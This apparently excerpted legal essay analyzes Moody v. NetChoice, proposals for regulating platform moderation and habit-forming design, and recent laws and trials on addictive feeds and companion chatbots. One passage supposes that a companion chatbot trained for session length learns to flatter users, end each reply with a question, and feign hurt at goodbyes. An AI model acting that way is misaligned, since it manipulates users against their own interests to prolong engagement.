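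Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* reprints the passage. Barrett considered it an editorial choice when people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, even if software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She left open whether a human being has still chosen to exclude a particular view when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it determine what is hateful. Alito had similar doubts, because even the programmers of such systems often can't explain the systems' decisions.

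The answer should depend on how much the owners decide for themselves. A company that gives the tool a detailed policy with examples has made most of the choices, while one that supplies a single adjective has made very few. Langvardt's approach makes the question less important. In a 2018 footnote, he wrote that the best analyses would treat the nonhuman origin of an algorithm's output as a "red herring." A user also loses the same audience whether a person or a model deletes the post.

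### Beyond the editorial analogy

In *The platforms should win the NetChoice content moderation cases—but narrowly*, five months before the decision, Langvardt and Rozenshtein urged the Court to strike down both laws without endorsing a broad editorial right. They found the states' goals compelling and the platforms' speech interest weak. But a law that burdens speech must fit its purpose, and they thought these laws would hurt the users they were supposed to help.

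Their example for Texas is a platform that carries news of ethnic violence. The law would require it to carry posts that deny or praise the violence, and to keep placing ads beside them. Advertisers would object, so the platform's cheapest lawful choice would be to remove the whole subject. Langvardt and Rozenshtein call this a "tax" on controversy. The enforcement rules add to it, since a user could sue over a single decision and recover legal fees if they won, while a platform that won could not.

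They expected Florida's law to produce a flood of junk posts, because it let any registered candidate post without limit and barred platforms from demoting anyone's posts about a candidate. Platforms might not even be able to honor a user's request to block a candidate.

Nobody has been able to check these predictions properly, because courts blocked both laws. The real-world example given for Texas is Meta's removal of news in Canada, but Meta did that to avoid paying publishers, not to avoid a neutrality rule. The prediction about Florida is safer because it follows from the statute's wording.

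The Court said more about editorial rights than Langvardt and Rozenshtein had wanted. In their 2025 article, they tried to preserve room for regulation with an argument that The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) summarizes:

1. *Moody* binds lower courts only on how to handle facial challenges. Kagan's discussion of editing is dicta, and by the authors' count five justices expressed doubts about broad editorial rights in separate opinions.
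2. The editorial analogy misleads. (The phrase is older than their article, and appears in the title of Whitney (2018), *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy*.) Platforms delete posts, suspend users, and promote or demote content, and no single label fits all of that.
3. Courts should weigh each rule's burden on expression against the government's reasons for it. A small platform with a cause has a stronger claim than a huge one that presents itself as a public square. Users have an interest in reaching an audience, and the public has an interest in worthwhile discussion that hate speech and disinformation don't crowd out.
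4. Courts must look at the details, because a badly designed rule can reduce the speech it was meant to protect.

The claim about dicta is the weakest part of the argument. Kagan explained the law so that the lower courts would not repeat the Fifth Circuit's mistake, and judges seldom ignore such instructions from five justices. The authors need Barrett to reach their count of five doubters, but she joined the whole opinion. Eric Goldman, in an analysis for the Cato Institute, calls the remand anticlimactic but reads the majority opinion as protecting content moderation and endangering much of both laws. Bhagwat likewise treats the Court as having now recognized the platforms' editorial rights.

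The criticism of the analogy is stronger, and Kagan's opinion partly supports it. She suggested that curating a feed may create an expressive product, while transmitting direct messages does not. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online* emphasizes how few activities the majority opinion covered.

Langvardt and Rozenshtein think three types of regulation could survive: content-neutral design requirements, procedural protections for users, and narrow rights of access. One such right of access would be a rule against closing candidates' accounts during a campaign, which they called reasonable in 2024. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* also says the majority opinion leaves room for content-neutral rules and competition law.

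### Banning viewpoint-based removal

Langvardt and Rozenshtein don't oppose neutrality duties in principle. They would let platforms remove apparent lies and marginal content of kinds that reliably cost them revenue. A plaintiff would have to show some fault and more than one biased decision. A neutrality duty with those limits would do much better than the Texas law on their test, because platforms would have less reason to remove whole subjects.

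If Kagan's discussion in *Moody* binds lower courts, careful drafting can't save a law meant to produce a better mix of views. The state would need a different purpose, such as keeping people connected to a dominant channel of communication. That purpose has some precedent. In 1997, the Court upheld a federal rule requiring cable operators to carry local television stations, partly to preserve free broadcasting for households without cable.

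If a legislature writes exceptions to the ban by listing the hateful opinions platforms may remove, it favors some viewpoints over others. A general exception for content that loses money avoids this problem, but it largely lets advertisers decide what is removed. The ban would then do little for the unpopular speakers Langvardt worried about in 2018.

### Requiring explanations

A platform that must explain its removals can still remove what it likes. Texas requires platforms to give the user a reason and to answer an appeal within 14 days. Florida requires a "thorough rationale" within seven days, along with an account of how the platform found the post.

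Courts ask whether such a disclosure rule unduly burdens speech. The Eleventh Circuit thought Florida's did, because platforms make millions of these decisions a day. The Fifth Circuit thought platforms could comply with the Texas rule by expanding the complaint systems they already had. The Supreme Court sent that question back to the lower courts along with the others.

A duty to explain removals looks strange if platforms are like newspapers, since a newspaper owes nobody a reason for rejecting a letter. Balkinization (2025) notes this tension in *Moody* and suggests that the real issue is whether platforms govern their users arbitrarily, which is close to Langvardt's view. A user who learns why a platform removed a post can correct it, appeal or complain in public.

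A moderator who spends ten seconds on a decision can't write a thorough rationale for it, and a platform that had to give one to every spammer might leave more spam up. Florida's version would probably fail the user-centered test for these reasons, though a short standard notice with an exception for spam and fake accounts would probably pass.

Monteiro (2026) argues that neutrality rules would disable moderation that users need, and that procedural duties would leave the platforms in charge. He proposes "platform federalism," in which communities of users govern themselves and bargain collectively with the company over its remaining powers. This addresses the concentration of power more directly than requiring explanations from platforms would, but it requires a great many people to take part. Langvardt (2018) notes that few American parents ever used the V-chip, a filter built into their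 televisions, which gives reason to doubt that enough users would participate.

### Too much discretion

Some critics reject the premise that automation weakens a platform's claim to editorial rights. In the podcast episode *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, Barthold called Justice Barrett's opinion "wholly wrong" and argued that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI. Volokh, who has argued with two co-authors that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, was more cautious and said the justices had raised important questions.

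Langvardt and Rozenshtein can accept that algorithmic editing is sometimes speech, because they ask how strong the platform's interest is, not whether it exists. Their argument works well for a feed that merely follows a user's clicks, but less well for written community standards, which express the company's own judgments even when software applies them.

A more serious objection is that their test gives judges and legislators too much freedom. Two judges could weigh the same three interests and reach opposite results, and a legislature that dislikes a platform can describe almost any rule as helping the platform's users. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* warns that too much regulation of algorithmic curation invites government control over the flow of information.

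The Texas law shows that this danger is real. According to the record, officials passed it because they thought the feeds were biased against conservatives. Langvardt and Rozenshtein would strike the law down for poor design, which implies that a better-drafted law with the same motive might survive. Kagan's approach addresses the motive directly. Courts could combine the two approaches by first requiring the state to show a purpose other than rebalancing opinion, and only then asking how the rule affects users.

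In 2016, Langvardt warned that softened First Amendment tests spread to political speech, which also supports the objection. A flexible test for platforms carries the same risk, and he has conceded this since 2020.

### The courts since *Moody*

Lower courts have readily adopted the procedural half of the decision. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the trial court to determine what the law covers. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit reviewed a California law on children's social media provision by provision. It held that NetChoice lacked standing to challenge the limits on personalized feeds, upheld a private-by-default setting under intermediate scrutiny, and found that a ban on showing children the "likes" on posts failed strict scrutiny.

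The court's approach resembles the rule-by-rule review that Langvardt and Rozenshtein recommend, but the court sorted the provisions by the usual levels of scrutiny instead of adopting their three-way balance. The California law was also about children and compulsive use, not about which opinions a platform must carry.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to rule against a platform. A ten-year-old girl had died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it, and her mother sued. The court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, as *Moody* suggested, Section 230's shield for users' posts did not protect TikTok from claims based on its recommendations. A platform that claims editorial rights may therefore be liable for some of what it recommends, as a newspaper can be for what it publishes.

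## Whether habit-forming design can be regulated

A law against compulsive use can regulate how an app delivers posts, such as how its feed loads and when it sends notifications, without restricting which posts the platform carries. In *Regulating Habit-Forming Technology*, Langvardt (2019) wrote that it was unclear how many laws of this kind the First Amendment would allow. Regulators have since won some important rulings, though mostly early in litigation.

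### The slot machine comparison

Langvardt writes about software that borrows the casino industry's behavioral methods to keep people using it. Slot machine designers try to maximize "time on device," and so do developers who earn money from advertising or small in-game purchases. Natasha Schüll, an anthropologist who studies machine gambling, traces major elements of social media design to the gambling industry in research cited by WGCU News (2026).

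Langvardt's examples of habit-forming design include red notification badges and loot boxes, which are random prizes sold to video game players. Another is Snapchat's "streak," which rewards friends for messaging each other every day, so anyone who stops lets the other person down.

He says such design predictably leads most people to spend more time on their devices than they would like, including about five hours a day on their phones, and leads a "substantial minority" to develop problems similar to problem gambling. The Regulatory Review's *Put the Phone Down* (2019), a summary of the article, adds that the algorithms that hold people's attention also cause political harm by feeding them polarizing material.

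The comparison with problem gambling matters most in court and is the hardest to prove, because heavy phone use can be a symptom of loneliness or depression as well as a cause. Blaming a single feature is harder still, as Langvardt and Tierney found with investment apps. They cited research showing that Robinhood's users trade the stocks its leaderboards display, but they doubted that the app's confetti drives people to risky trades as much as the thrill of making money does.

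### The regulator's options

Some of the tools Langvardt considered in 2019 are mild. Apps could carry warnings, report how long someone has been using them, or detect a pattern of problem use and suggest a break. Many apps already have timers, but these are turned off and hidden in a settings menu. A regulator could require developers to turn them on by default.

Other tools are more severe. A regulator could ban red badges or animations, force breaks after long sessions, or cap a user's spending at, say, $100 a month. Legislatures could also restrict targeted advertising or cap advertising revenue, which would make long sessions less profitable. Langvardt found precedents in Washington State, where gambling law covers some casino-themed phone games, and in China, where games must become less rewarding after long periods of play. He thought the Federal Trade Commission could take some of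 these measures under its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices.

Langvardt agrees that the government shouldn't decide which pastimes are worthwhile. He argues that rules on habit-forming design would leave people freer to choose, and compares them to laws on spam and local rules about shrubbery and house paint. The house paint comparison is weaker than the spam one, because house paint rules spare neighbors from looking at an ugly house, and an app mostly affects the person who installed it.

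### How developers would challenge a design rule

Langvardt expected developers to challenge many of these rules, because courts treat social media, video games and code as expression. In their 2022 essay, he and Tierney worked through the likely argument against a ban on confetti and push notifications in trading apps:

1. Sounds and images usually count as speech, even if they convey very little. One court found enough expression in a poker game with a Western color scheme and an animated lasso.
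2. Video games and software count as speech too, so the visual effects in an app's interface should also count.
3. The ban is content-based. Confetti arguably tells users that trading is good, and a rule against confetti only in trading apps singles out that message.
4. The court therefore applies strict scrutiny, which the ban would probably fail.

Langvardt and Tierney found such arguments formalistic and a little silly, but warned regulators to take them seriously. Requiring a feature may be no safer legally than banning one, because a court could call the requirement compelled speech. The warnings Langvardt suggested in 2019 face this problem. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made crisis pregnancy centers tell patients about state-funded contraception and abortion. A report of minutes spent would be easier to defend than a warning that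 an app is addictive, since the developer can dispute that the app is addictive.

The industry's best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which in 2011 struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games communicate ideas as books and films do, through characters, dialogue and plot, and also through the player's interaction with the virtual world. When California argued that this interaction made games different, Scalia replied that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been choosing how the plot unfolds for decades. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, calls the opinion a bulwark against attempts to weaken free speech protection for new technologies.

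Scalia's point about interaction helps developers, because most habit-forming features are interactive. But California had defined the forbidden games by what they depicted, including killing and maiming, so *Brown* doesn't settle whether a rule that applies regardless of what a game depicts would be constitutional. A game can tell the same story without loot boxes, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Would freedom of speech beat loot box legislation?* suggests that the First Amendment defense may not work as well for them as it did for violent games.

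Langvardt sees room to regulate habit-forming design where a rule restricts very little of technology companies' expression. He adds that well-drafted rules might improve online speech by reducing distraction and encouraging deliberation. In court, a state would be unwise to argue that its rule improves speech, and safer arguing that it prevents compulsive use. A state that says it is slowing down feeds to make political debate calmer is defending the law by its effect on what people say, and the majority in *Moody* rejected a similar purpose.

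The 2022 essay recommends regulating the business model instead of the software. Brokers may not "churn" an account, meaning trade excessively in it to earn fees. Langvardt and Tierney wanted securities regulators to build on that policy when an app encourages overtrading, rather than issue rules about features such as confetti animations. Regulators would also avoid having to respond each time a company replaced a banned feature with a new one. Robinhood dropped its confetti in 2021 and immediately introduced other celebratory animations.

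### Scrolling, random rewards and a clinging chatbot

Langvardt treats loot boxes as a design that the government may have good reason to regulate. The rest of this comparison is an inference from his arguments.

Endless scrolling is probably the easiest of the three features to regulate. The app loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, so there is no natural place to stop. A rule requiring a "next page" button would apply regardless of the posts' content and would remove none of them, so a court should apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would still need evidence that the button helps, which it may lack if most people tap the button without thinking.

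Randomly timed rewards keep people trying because any attempt might succeed. With loot boxes, the player pays for the attempt, and governments have long regulated the sale of chances to win a prize. An app can produce a similar effect without charging users by holding back "likes" and delivering them in bursts. A rule requiring prompt delivery would regulate only timing. But the feed also provides random rewards, since the next post may be dull or wonderful, and a legislature can't make it predictable without controlling which posts people see.

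A companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, is the hardest case. If its developer trains the model to maximize the length of conversations, the model may learn to flatter the user, end each reply with a question, and write as if hurt when the user says goodbye. The habit-forming part of the product is what the chatbot writes, not a button or badge that could be removed, so a ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes would be content-based.

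The state could instead forbid developers from using session length as a training goal. This rule is close to Langvardt's advice about business models and doesn't prohibit any particular sentence. A developer would answer that the state's whole purpose is to change what the model writes. Limiting session length or requiring reminders to take a break would avoid much of that objection, but wouldn't change the clinging replies.

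### Whether design can be separated from expression

Critics of these laws think the chatbot only makes obvious what is true of every expressive product. Novelists, for example, end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and nobody thinks a state could require a stopping point every ten pages. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, published by Reason (2025), argues that features some people find hard to give up are enjoyable for others, probably most users. On this view, the First Amendment protects these features, and general talk of addiction and dopamine can't justify restricting them.

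The Regulatory Review's *Detoxifying Addictive Tech* (2024) includes a reply from Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, who wants courts to allow some regulation of addictive design without letting states bar expression. Langvardt's emphasis on limiting the burden on expression suggests a way to do this. A court could ask whether users can still get the same material, in much the same form, without the feature. They can if the feature is endless scrolling, but not if it is a cliffhanger, and mostly not if it is a chatbot's manner of speaking.

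This test does not help when people can't resist the content itself. In *Addiction and Expression*, Morgan asks which American tradition should then give way, the power to regulate addictive products such as tobacco and gambling or the near-immunity of books and games from content regulation. After *Brown*, the Supreme Court would probably protect books and games, at least without much better proof of harm than California had in that case.

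### California's addictive-feeds law

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed," which roughly means recommendations based on the user's past behavior. Until 2027 the rule applies only if the platform knows the user is a minor. After that, platforms will have to determine users' ages.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, its September 2025 ruling on this law, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether such feeds are speech. It held that NetChoice lacked standing to raise that question because the answer depended on how each member company's algorithm worked. The court also rejected the argument that "addictive feed" was too vague, according to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings*. The ban on showing "like" counts failed because it forbade platforms to display a particular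 kind of information, which the private-by-default setting did not do.

Meta, Google and TikTok then challenged the feed rule themselves, and in August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block it. The judge considered personalized feeds for minors a "mirror" of the users' own interests and not free speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). The *Moody* majority had left room for this view by declining to decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are protected speech. But most large platforms also apply their own content standards, so their feeds may not reflect only users' interests.

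The ruling is more favorable to regulation than Langvardt's position requires, since he can accept that a feed is partly expressive and still defend a rule that burdens expression lightly. It also focuses more on the companies' interests than on the users'. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) presents EFF's argument that teenagers have a right to receive recommended posts from other people, whether or not the platform is speaking. SB 976 reduces the burden by still letting teenagers search for posts and follow accounts, though the loss is greatest for those who don't yet know what to look for.

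In September 2026, with the litigation still under way, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that bars social media companies from offering teenagers personalized accounts with addictive features, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) describes an Arkansas law against algorithms or design features that could "cause" a user to become addicted, buy drugs, develop an eating disorder or commit suicide. NetChoice is challenging it. The Arkansas law is harder to defend than a rule about scrolling, because a platform would have to guess which posts might lead someone to those harms, and the safest course would be to remove those posts.

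### The social media trials

Langvardt's 2019 proposals were for legislatures and agencies, but juries have also begun to judge addictive design. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta in cases over harm to young users, and the California jury also found against Google. Hendrix (2026), in *Olivier Sylvain Wants to Reclaim the Internet from Big Tech*, reports that observers expect more such suits. At the California trial, the plaintiff's lawyer accused the companies of building "digital casinos," a comparison Langvardt also makes.

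These suits depend on separating design from content, partly to get around Section 230, but courts have not drawn the line consistently. A Massachusetts trial court let the state's case against Meta proceed in 2024 because it rested mainly on "conduct and product design," according to ICLE's *The Law & Economics of Online Speech Platforms and Unfair Product Design*. But Lawfare describes other claims against Meta that failed under Section 230, including one about the timing and clustering of notifications, even though notification timing should be among the easiest features to separate from what users post.

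The verdicts don't settle the First Amendment question, which appeals courts will probably have to answer. They also provide little evidence of how many users a feature harms, since a jury in a personal injury case decides what happened to one plaintiff. Another teenager dropped his case in July 2026, shortly before trial. Masnick and Bode say in *Addiction stories* that he had been forced to disclose that he had asked ChatGPT about his father's remark that the suit would make him a million dollars.

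A verdict is also less specific than the rules Langvardt proposed. A jury that finds a whole app negligently designed doesn't say what the company should change, whereas a statute can require the company to turn on its timers.

### Companion chatbot laws

Legislators have mostly avoided regulating how companion chatbots hold people's attention. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, every three hours they must also remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot isn't human. New York requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

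An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps to prevent their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The legislature removed that provision before passing the bill. It came closest to Langvardt's concerns, but it would also have raised the hardest constitutional question, because a chatbot encourages more use largely through what it says.

One of the bills Newsom signed in September 2026 requires AI companies to adopt guardrails against suicide and self-harm among teenagers. This duty depends on the content of the conversation, so a developer could demand strict scrutiny if a court decides that a chatbot's output is speech. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* left that question open. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have a compelling interest in preventing suicide and would mainly have to show that the guardrails don't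 block conversations unnecessarily, such as a teenager's questions about a friend's death. The three-hour reminder would be easier to defend because it states a fact the developer can hardly dispute and applies whatever the conversation is about.
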